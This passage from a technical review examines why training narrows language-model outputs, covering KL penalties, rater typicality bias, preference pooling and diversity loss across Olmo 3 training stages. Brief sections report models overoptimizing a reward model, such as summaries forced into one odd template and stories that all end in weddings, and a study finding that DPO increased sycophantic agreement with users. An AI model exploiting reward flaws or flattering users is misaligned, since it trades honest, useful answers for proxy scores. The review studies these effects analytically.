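Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and state that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but their proof covers only the reward term. A penalty replaces each reward r_i with r_i − β · log(p_i/π_ref,i), which falls as outcome i becomes more likely relative to the reference policy. With that change, training in their model converges to the KL-penalized optimum, where the odds between outcomes are finite. Later in the paper, they say more moderately that KL opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

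Their grid experiment isolates the effect of frequency. An agent moves across a grid to one of two end points with identical rewards, and there are 35 paths to A and 7 to B. The researchers trained the agent with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each sampled attempt with others in the same group, and added a bonus for randomness. The agent found both end points early in training but eventually went to A almost every time. Using all 42 paths equally would have taken it to A 83% of the time, so the number of paths explains A's initial lead but not the near-total collapse.

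When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, A and B stayed about equally common. This supports their explanation, since the division cancels the larger updates that common outcomes receive. The agent still used only a few of the paths to each end point. In a second grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO again concentrated on one region, even with the same kind of bonus.

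GX-Chen and colleagues saw a similar result in Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally as long as the format was right. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often.

With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the odds of 1 versus 2 the same as in the starting model at every β, so it does not explain this result. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe can turn a modest lead for 1 into a large one, but in their idealized model it cannot make the less likely of two equally rewarded outcomes overtake the other. The runs that settled on 2 probably did so by chance, because real training uses small samples.

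Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found more evidence that sampling matters. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Variety kept falling even after the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, when the average update should be zero because every path the model produces earns the same reward. They show that this form of training is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. A path missing by chance from one batch loses a little probability, is then less likely to appear in the next, and can eventually disappear.

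These experiments used exact rewards, so reward-model error could not have affected the results. They also weaken the claim that the objective alone causes narrowing. Wang and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step, could preserve variety at full training accuracy when it was given rewards for intermediate steps.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the formula for the optimum. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them, applying a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both. They argue that the optimal policy under such a penalty gives every available action some probability and therefore cannot collapse.

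The premise is correct because the exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so any answer that is possible under the reference policy stays possible. The conclusion follows only if "collapse" means that some answers have a probability of exactly zero. At odds of e^100 to 1, a model that had produced a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given the less likely one, and a user could not distinguish that answer from an impossible one.

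*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a more quantitative version of the objection. It concerns training without known answers, in which the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The method ignores the final answer when computing updates and penalties, so the model cannot simply learn to repeat one answer. One lemma states that if the model instead collapses its reasoning, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that collapse changes a fixed fraction of the positions in the text, and that each change adds at least some minimum amount to the penalty.

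Whether this penalty deters collapse depends on β. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, a solution is 1,000 tokens long, and collapse adds 0.1 nats at half of those tokens, or 50 nats in total. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 5 points, five times the maximum reward. At a β of 0.001, it is 0.05 points, which even a small gain in accuracy would offset.

A policy can also lose variety without changing a fixed fraction of its text. If the reference policy used a certain method in 1% of its solutions, a policy that always uses that method and otherwise writes as before has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, regardless of solution length. The lemma applies to reasoning that becomes repetitive throughout, but readers may care more about the choice of method, or of a story's plot, which a model can make in its first few sentences.

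KL penalties preserve some variety in practice. In the path-finding study, Wang and colleagues found that a penalty helped the trained model keep producing different valid paths and generalize better when the starting model was already reasonably capable, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about degree. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can be at most 1/β nats from the reference policy, because beyond that the penalty would exceed the largest possible gain. That limit is 10 nats at a β of 0.1 and 1,000 nats at 0.001. Even a 10-nat shift can confine a policy to answers that made up one in 22,000 of the reference policy's outputs, so a KL penalty of ordinary strength does little to guarantee variety when the reward favours a narrow set of answers.

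### How far real training goes

The figure of e^100 in this argument depends on a β at the low end of what developers use. Slocum and colleagues gave a usual range of 0.01 to 0.1. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their length experiments, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 would give odds of 12 to 1. The scale of the rewards matters just as much, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A gap of 0.1 is large if rewards run from 0 to 1, but some reward models give scores that differ by several points, so even a moderate β can produce extreme odds.

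Real training also stops long before it could reach such odds. Sinha and colleagues' equation gives an idea of the time involved. For two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward, with no KL penalty, the log odds L at time t satisfy

L + sinh(L) = (reward gap) · t

Once the odds are large, they grow only in proportion to training time, because the worse answer becomes rare and the updates shrink. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 takes about 7.5 times as long as reaching 10 to 1, reaching 1,000 to 1 takes 70 times as long, and reaching e^100 to 1 would take about 10^42 times as long. Growth in this case is much slower than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe.

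However, stopping training early does not necessarily preserve variety. If a model favors one answer by 100 to 1, a user who asks the same question ten times will get that answer every time in about nine cases out of ten. A trained model will be less concentrated than the exact optimum, but a much milder concentration is enough for users to notice.

GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly concerns the final optimum, so they tested whether changing that optimum helps when training stops early. Their method, MARA, changes it by raising the rewards of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The ordinary runs, which didn't use MARA, are also informative. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on user prompts with a learned reward model, then generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate set of creative questions.

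| | Before training | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |
| Variety of meaning (embedding distance) | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Variety of wording (distinct n-grams) | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |

RLOO is a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Under both methods, the reward rose by about 4 points or more, while the number of distinct answers fell by much less than its standard error of about 0.25. Variety of meaning fell by about an eighth, and variety of wording increased. The starting model had already been through post-training and gave only about four distinct answers in ten, so it may have had less variety to lose. Even so, these runs ended far from giving only one answer to each prompt. In contrast, the model asked to choose between 1 and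 2 collapsed almost completely within 500 steps, although both choices earned the same reward.

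## The view that human preferences are themselves narrow

An optimizer can only magnify differences in reward that already exist, and a reward model learns those differences from people's choices. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of narrowing in those choices. On this view, answers can converge even if the reward model is accurate and the optimizer works as designed, because raters favour conventional text or because a single score cannot represent people who disagree.

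Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of this kind in *Verbalized Sampling*. They say mode collapse is inherent to preference data and could persist even with a perfect reward model and optimizer.

### A taste for familiar text

Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues base the idea on older findings in psychology. People come to like what they have encountered often, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To model the bias, the researchers split the reward into two parts:

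r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and log π_ref(y) is the log probability a base model assigns to the answer, used as a measure of how typical it is. The weight α is zero if raters don't care about typicality and positive if they favour it.

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more likely under a base model also tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of being the more helpful one rose from about 41% to 59% as its relative likelihood went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Using all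 28,283 pairs, with a statistical control for correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Most other preference datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so for four of them Zhang and colleagues only counted how often the preferred answer was also the one the base model gave a higher probability. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The two datasets with only human judgements averaged about 54% (a set of summaries) and 59% (HelpSteer2). UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, also averaged about 59%. The preference for likely text is therefore not specifically human, and replacing human raters with a language model would probably not remove it.

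### How a mild bias produces a dominant answer

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y) / β) · exp(α · log π_ref(y) / β)

The last factor equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, so among equally useful answers, those more likely under the reference model gain probability at the expense of the rest. Without the bias, these answers would keep their reference odds at any β. The table shows the effect on four equally useful answers when α = 0.57.

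| | γ | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 1.57 | 48% | 31% | 16% | 5% |
| β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| β = 0.01 | 58 | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

The table is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log likelihood of the whole answer. If raters respond to the per-token average, the exponent for answers of T tokens each is 1 + α/(βT). At β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for one-token answers but only 1.06 for 100-token answers. With an exponent of 1.06, the first answer's share rises from 40% to 41%.

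Typicality bias can still affect long answers if some are worded more predictably than others. The published figures imply that one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs was about 0.6 nats per token. A gap of that size adds about 0.35 to the reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more predictable answer by about 33. So the fitted weights predict strong narrowing of very short answers, such as names, and a drift towards bland wording in long ones. They do not predict that a model will settle on one of several story plots that it can write equally fluently.

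### What a different prompt recovers

If training has only sharpened the base model's distribution, the less typical answers should still be available. Zhang and colleagues try to retrieve them with verbalized sampling, a prompting method that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke but several jokes when the user asks for a distribution of them.

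The researchers compared this prompt with requests for one answer at a time and requests for a plain list. The first three rows of the table give embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over models. The last row gives the share of all valid answers that appeared in 100 attempts at questions such as "Name a US state".

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
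| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Questions with many valid answers | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Across the creative tasks, verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People who rated pairs of outputs also found them more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the score for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01. But plain lists of jokes scored 2.93, and across the table plain lists account for between 59% and 95% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for several answers together, which keeps the earlier answers in context so the model can avoid repeating them.

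Zhang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model from the open Tulu 3 family, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. On poems, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling. The researchers say verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% when they asked for one poem at a time.

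This recovery shows that the trained model can still write varied poems, but it is much weaker evidence about why an ordinary request no longer produces them. Typicality bias would make one kind of poem dominant without erasing the others, but so would an error in the reward model, or an optimizer that magnified a real difference in quality. All three change how probability is divided among the answers to an ordinary prompt, and in each case a different prompt can bring back the variety. The word "recovery" may also overstate the result, because the score measures how much the poems differ from each other, and a model can write five different poems without writing the ones its base version would have written.

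A bias in how raters compare answers also cannot explain most of the loss, which came before the model had trained on any comparisons. The score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% during supervised fine-tuning. The people or models that wrote the training examples may have favoured conventional text too, but the HelpSteer analysis did not measure this.

### When raters disagree

Preferences can also become narrow when developers combine them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time.

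Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call such an outcome preference collapse, meaning that the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In an appendix, they attribute it to a β below 1, as in this example, but in their main analysis they attribute it to the reference policy. Suppose β = 1 and 60% of raters prefer B, but the reference policy favours A by 9 to 1. The optimal policy still favours A by 6 to 1, contrary to the majority's preference. This kind of collapse is caused by the model's tendencies before preference training, not by human preferences.

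Xiao and colleagues tested whether the reference policies were lopsided in Llama-2-7B and a smaller model. They sampled two answers to each prompt and calculated the first answer's share of their combined probability. The share was usually close to 0 or 1 for the reference policy, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added token. If so, the result is weak evidence that minority opinions are disappearing, because two paragraphs arguing for the same opinion would also have very different probabilities if one were longer.

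Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, blame the use of a single reward. They present a proof that one reward function cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences, and argue that training then serves the majority group and ignores the minority. Even a reward that accurately summarizes the pooled preferences can misrepresent those of every group.

Pooling raters' preferences can favour an answer that few people like best. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a result that combining raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals voters rank below it. Suppose 45% of raters rank three answers in the order A, C, B, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, A, B. Only 10% of raters rank C first, but it beats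 each rival in 55% of comparisons and so gets the highest score. If raters compare all pairs equally often and the three answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives C about 75% of the time, A 20% and B 5%. So the policy usually gives an inoffensive answer that 90% of raters ranked second, even if no rater prefers bland text.

Whether preference collapse is a fault depends on what the model is for. In the 60/40 example, a model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen user's preference 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the raters' split matches it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Collapse is therefore the better policy when the model gives a single answer to an unknown user. It fails when someone uses the model to find out what people think, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain choosing a new dish, or when a user asks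 repeatedly and wants alternatives.

### Equally good but different answers

The aggregation argument depends on people's tastes varying, and *Artificial Hivemind* measures how much they do. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for slogans or metaphors. They obtained 25 independent ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

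People's own answers also tend to be more varied than those of chat models. Skobelev and colleagues compared four instruction-tuned models with respondents to three large social surveys, measuring how often two answers to the same question match. For three of the models, the typical rate was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate, so these models effectively chose among about a third to two-thirds as many answers as people did. This suggests that people do not all want or believe the same thing, and that if human preferences are narrow, it is in what raters reward or in how developers combine their votes.

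Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language models acting as judges. The correlations were lower among answers that people had rated as similarly good, and among answers on which raters disagreed. The researchers argue that current reward models do not give equally good answers equal scores, and that training then makes a model overvalue one of them.

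If that is right, it supports the overoptimization account, since a score gap between answers that raters like equally is an estimation error. But falling correlations are not enough to establish it, because removing the clearly better and worse answers would lower the correlation for a perfect reward model too. Suppose individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6 across all answers, a perfect reward model's scores would correlate at 0.95 with the averages. In a subset where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.15, the correlation would fall to 0.6. A more direct test would compare a reward model's score gaps between answers with nearly equal human ratings to its gaps between answers that people consider clearly different in quality.

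The study is better known for its results on similarity between models. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Typicality bias could produce this similarity, because base models trained on similar text have similar most likely responses, and sharpening would push each model towards the same one. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared training data and contamination by synthetic text as other possible causes.

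*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much the models agree. The original study counted answers as highly similar when their embedding similarity exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answers to the same prompt passed that threshold even when they expressed different ideas, although the original pairs passed it two to three times as often. They also found one dominant metaphor rather than two clusters. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of their own 750 responses and in 90.2% of a set shared by the original researchers, while weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, which agrees with the results of verbalized sampling.

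Neither study asked people to write metaphors about time. Many people might also have chosen a river, since the comparison is proverbial. Without human answers to compare, the river's dominance could mean that training exaggerated a common taste or that the models reproduce one.

### Typicality or fluency

The case for typicality bias depends on whether a base model's likelihood measures how typical an answer is. Zhang and colleagues justify this measure by noting that base models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, but they do not compare it with people's judgements of typicality. Likelihood per token also rises when text is grammatical, well organized, repetitive or close to the wording of the question. Some of these qualities make an answer more helpful, and raters who reward those are not showing a bias.

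Matching the pairs on correctness removes only part of this problem. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness, and how closely they follow the instructions. If clear writing is also more predictable, the fitted α will include some real usefulness that belongs in r_true. The weights of 0.57 and 0.65 are good evidence that raters prefer text to which base models assign high probability, but they do not measure how much of that preference is for familiar ideas and how much is for readable prose.

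An experiment could separate a preference for readable prose from a preference for familiar ideas. Researchers could ask people to choose between two equally clear answers, one with a common idea and one with an unusual idea. They could also pair a familiar idea in awkward prose with a fresh idea in smooth prose. If readability explains the HelpSteer result, raters should choose the smooth prose whichever idea it contains. In that case, a model trained on their choices could write more fluently without a narrower range of ideas.

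### Whether a taste for the familiar is an error

Even a real preference for the familiar may be legitimate, since a conventional response may be best for someone who wants a condolence letter or a simple explanation. But people who judge a claim truer because it is easy to read would probably disown that judgement if someone pointed it out. Repetition also matters, as it did with ChatGPT's goblin metaphors. A user who gets the same familiar joke five times in a row can reasonably complain, even though a rater may reasonably choose it once.

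How to classify the narrowing therefore depends on which errors count. A reward model that has learned typicality bias accurately has no estimation error. If only estimation errors count, the rise from 40% to 87% in the four-answer table is entirely faithful narrowing, and more comparisons from the same raters would not prevent it. But if people would reject the preference for familiar text on reflection, the whole typicality term is a specification error. If specification errors also count, the policy has exploited a flaw in the reward, and that flaw accounts for all of the lost variety.

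This narrowing would still not be overoptimization in the strict sense, which requires the gold reward to fall. If r_true is the gold reward and the four answers are equally useful, the gold reward stays the same no matter how often the policy repeats the first one. It would fall only if a typical answer replaced a more useful one, or if the gold reward also rewarded variety across answers.

A similar distinction applies to the 60/40 example. The reward gap of 0.405 matches the split in votes, so there is no estimation error. Every voter may stand by their vote, so there may be no specification error in any individual judgement. The mistake, if there is one, is that developers treat a record of disagreement as a measure of quality and then maximize it.

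## The view that other training stages and error removal explain most of the loss

A fourth explanation is that most of the narrowing comes from the answers a model imitates during supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the reward, and that part of the apparent loss of variety is only the disappearance of wrong answers. The early loss of variety in Tulu 3's poems, during supervised fine-tuning, fits this explanation.

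### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as Janus, popularised the phrase "mode collapse" among people who study language models, but it got the cause wrong. The post compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The base model gave varied replies to the question "Are bugs real?", while text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer and often gave the next word a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

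Janus also tried raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities during sampling. At 1.4 this made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before any sensible alternatives appeared. The model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's. If training had simply sharpened the base model's preferences, as typicality bias would, the order should have stayed the same.

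The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Several credible sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus published a correction and an apology, adding that nobody had challenged the assumption during months of discussions with dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour. OpenAI had described the method only as "similar but slightly different" and said that it used the same human feedback data. The correction therefore shows that this kind of collapse can occur without RLHF, but it does not rule out human feedback as a cause.

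The post also describes two models for which overoptimization is a much better explanation. One was an OpenAI summarizer trained too hard against a reward model, which wrote all its summaries to a single odd template that included the misspelling "postponees". The other, from an anecdote by Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, was overoptimized for positive sentiment. It ended every story with a wedding party, and at least once broke off a story to start an unrelated one about a wedding. Extreme overoptimization can evidently destroy variety of content. It is harder to tell how much it contributes to the loss of variety in an ordinary chat model that has been through several kinds of training.

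### Three routes from one base model

Researchers need copies of a model from before and after each training stage to find out which stage removes variety. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 such checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They note that earlier researchers had attributed the narrowing to different stages: DPO in stories, the reward stage in other creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

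Three lines of models start from the same Olmo 3 base. Think models write out their reasoning before answering and go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct models answer directly and go through the same three stages with different data. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and conversation. The researchers removed Think's written reasoning before measuring variety, so the results cover only final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

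| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Sixteen answers from the base model had a Vendi score of about 3.4, meaning they were as diverse as about 3.4 completely different answers. Sixteen from the finished Think and Instruct models scored about 1.8. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11%, so the true losses of diversity may be slightly larger.

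Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole net loss in the Think line. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for about a third of the net loss, but the split depends heavily on the task. The next table shows five of the 15 tasks. PRISM has prompts on contested topics, WritingPrompts has story prompts, XSum and CNN/DailyMail have news articles to summarize, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

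| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: DPO | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | −75% | −3% | −65% | −11% |
| WritingPrompts | −56% | −6% | −49% | −9% |
| XSum | −80% | −6% | −37% | −44% |
| CNN/DailyMail | −70% | −8% | −20% | −53% |
| TruthfulQA | −66% | −13% | −8% | −48% |

In stories and conversation, where users are most likely to want variety, most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning in both lines. DPO's large effect on Instruct came mainly from summaries, some mathematics and code tasks, and factual questions. On CNN/DailyMail, a language-model judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 20% of the time before DPO and 95% of the time after it, so much of the variety DPO removed there may have come from bad summaries.

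These figures do not measure how much each stage would have narrowed the model by itself. If fine-tuning and DPO would each, on their own, confine a model to the same third of its answers, whichever came first would appear to cause the whole loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect on Think to how little variety was left to remove. They had no model that went straight from the base to DPO, so the 4% figure does not show that DPO is harmless.

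The 38% for Instruct is also a net figure. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, and this second round, which used answers from more sources, restored a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first.

Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model, so their result is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on the HumanEval programming problems. Its programs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, but the correct ones were very similar to one another, with an average embedding distance of 0.071, compared with 0.439 for all its programs.

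### What the models imitated

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log π(y) over a set of example answers. This average is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the examples. If the examples are all alike and the model fits them perfectly, its answers will be all alike too, even without training on a reward.

Other models generated the training examples for Think, about 2.3 million according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report. QwQ-32B generated many of the mathematics and code solutions, and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to chat prompts. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as imitation of two teachers, but the conversational examples came from essentially one. Some prompts appeared up to 16 times with different solutions, though usually from the same model.

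The examples added for Instruct came from several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues think this wider range of sources explains why variety partly recovered. This is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the number of source models separately.

All these teachers had been through post-training. If optimizing a reward had narrowed DeepSeek R1's answers, Think would have learned the narrower range by imitation, and the loss would appear in the table under supervised fine-tuning. ChatGPT's goblins may have spread in a similar way. The 62% is therefore good evidence about when this model lost variety, but much weaker evidence about whether a reward was ultimately responsible. Fine-tuning one copy of the base on answers written by people and another on DeepSeek R1's answers to the same prompts would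 help to separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning itself from the effect of imitating a post-trained model.

The DPO stage is also unusual because no person or judge compared the answers in the Think pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The model could therefore learn to favour anything that distinguishes a large Qwen model from a small one, and "estimation error" has no clear meaning because there were no raters' preferences to estimate.

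One study suggests that training on large-versus-small pairs can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined an Olmo 3 DPO mix with 125,000 of these pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by GPT. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the large-versus-small pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on the judged pairs alone. A stage that removes little variety from conversation may still make a model more sycophantic, so sycophancy and the loss of variety need not have the same cause.

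The final stage used mostly verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, though a language model scored the answers to general chat prompts, which made up about 20% of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's. Unlike InstructGPT, neither line was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model based on human comparisons, so the study provides no estimate of how much variety such training would have removed.

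Kirk and colleagues did test that method, but Skobelev and colleagues point out that Kirk's team found a loss of variety in summaries and no meaningful difference for instruction following.

All 13 Olmo checkpoints also belong to one model family and are the same size. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model showed a similar early loss on poems, which suggests the result is not limited to small models. But Tulu 3 is not a fully independent check, because Olmo 3's fine-tuning data reuses many of its prompts.

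### Fine-tuning can also leave outputs too varied

If supervised fine-tuning narrows a model only because its examples are narrow, varied examples should have the opposite effect. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with the matching rate from their survey comparison, which they call collision probability:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

Four equally common answers have a collision probability of 0.25. The researchers divided the model's collision probability by that of the people it was meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion.

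With a limited number of examples, fine-tuning can miss in either direction. The expected ratio is

1 + (variance + |b|² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

Here p is the target distribution, the variance is how much the model's probabilities differ between repeated training runs, and b is the gap between their average and the target. The first two terms in the brackets can only increase repetition, but the last can be negative and outweigh them.

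Suppose 90% of people give one answer and 10% give another, so their collision probability is 0.82. A model that starts at 50–50 and reaches only 70–30 has a collision probability of 0.58, a ratio of 0.71 to the human value. Its answers are too varied because it has not finished learning. Now suppose that people are evenly split, and half of all training runs end at 70–30 and half at 30–70. The runs match people on average, but the answers from each one are too repetitive, with a ratio of 1.16.

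Both kinds of error appeared when the researchers trained small models on artificial languages. They also appeared when four existing chat models were asked to solve programming problems. The models' ratios relative to human programs ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. On three large social surveys, all four models came close to the human level after enough fine-tuning on people's responses.

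Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01 nats and people effectively choose among four answers, the model must effectively choose among at least 2.9. This bound is useful for short survey responses but not for long text, because an error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then allows any gap.

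These results are evidence against the idea that supervised fine-tuning always causes collapse. They suggest that the choice of examples caused the large loss in Olmo 3, but they do not explain why the models that wrote those examples had narrow outputs.

### The format of the answer

The conversation format might also restrict a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested one version of this idea by making the Think models skip their written reasoning. On PRISM, embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model, and on GSM8K it barely changed. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that skipping the reasoning does not recover variety on any task.

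Their own results contradict the second claim for summaries. When the finished Think model skipped its reasoning, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and more than doubled on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also became much worse. On the Reddit posts, a judge preferred only 12.5% of them to the reference, down from 38%, so the extra variety may have consisted largely of bad summaries.

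Another part of the format is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that chat templates cause diversity collapse. Janus had noticed something similar in 2022. Text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, but this helped far less when the same code appeared inside a chat.

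A chat template cannot fully explain the loss of diversity, because markers that a base model has never seen have no special meaning until training gives them one. The template may instead cue habits the model learned in post-training. A study that gives the base model plain text and the chat model a template changes both the weights and the format, so it cannot separate their effects.

### How much of the loss is the removal of wrong answers

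Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, so correcting them will look like a loss of variety. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. Any fall in distance among the correct answers counts as real narrowing.

They report that 83% of the loss was genuine on IFEval, which tests instructions such as word limits, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On HumanEval, the genuine share was less than 10%. The table uses the study's published averages to show the calculation for the finished Instruct model.

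| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
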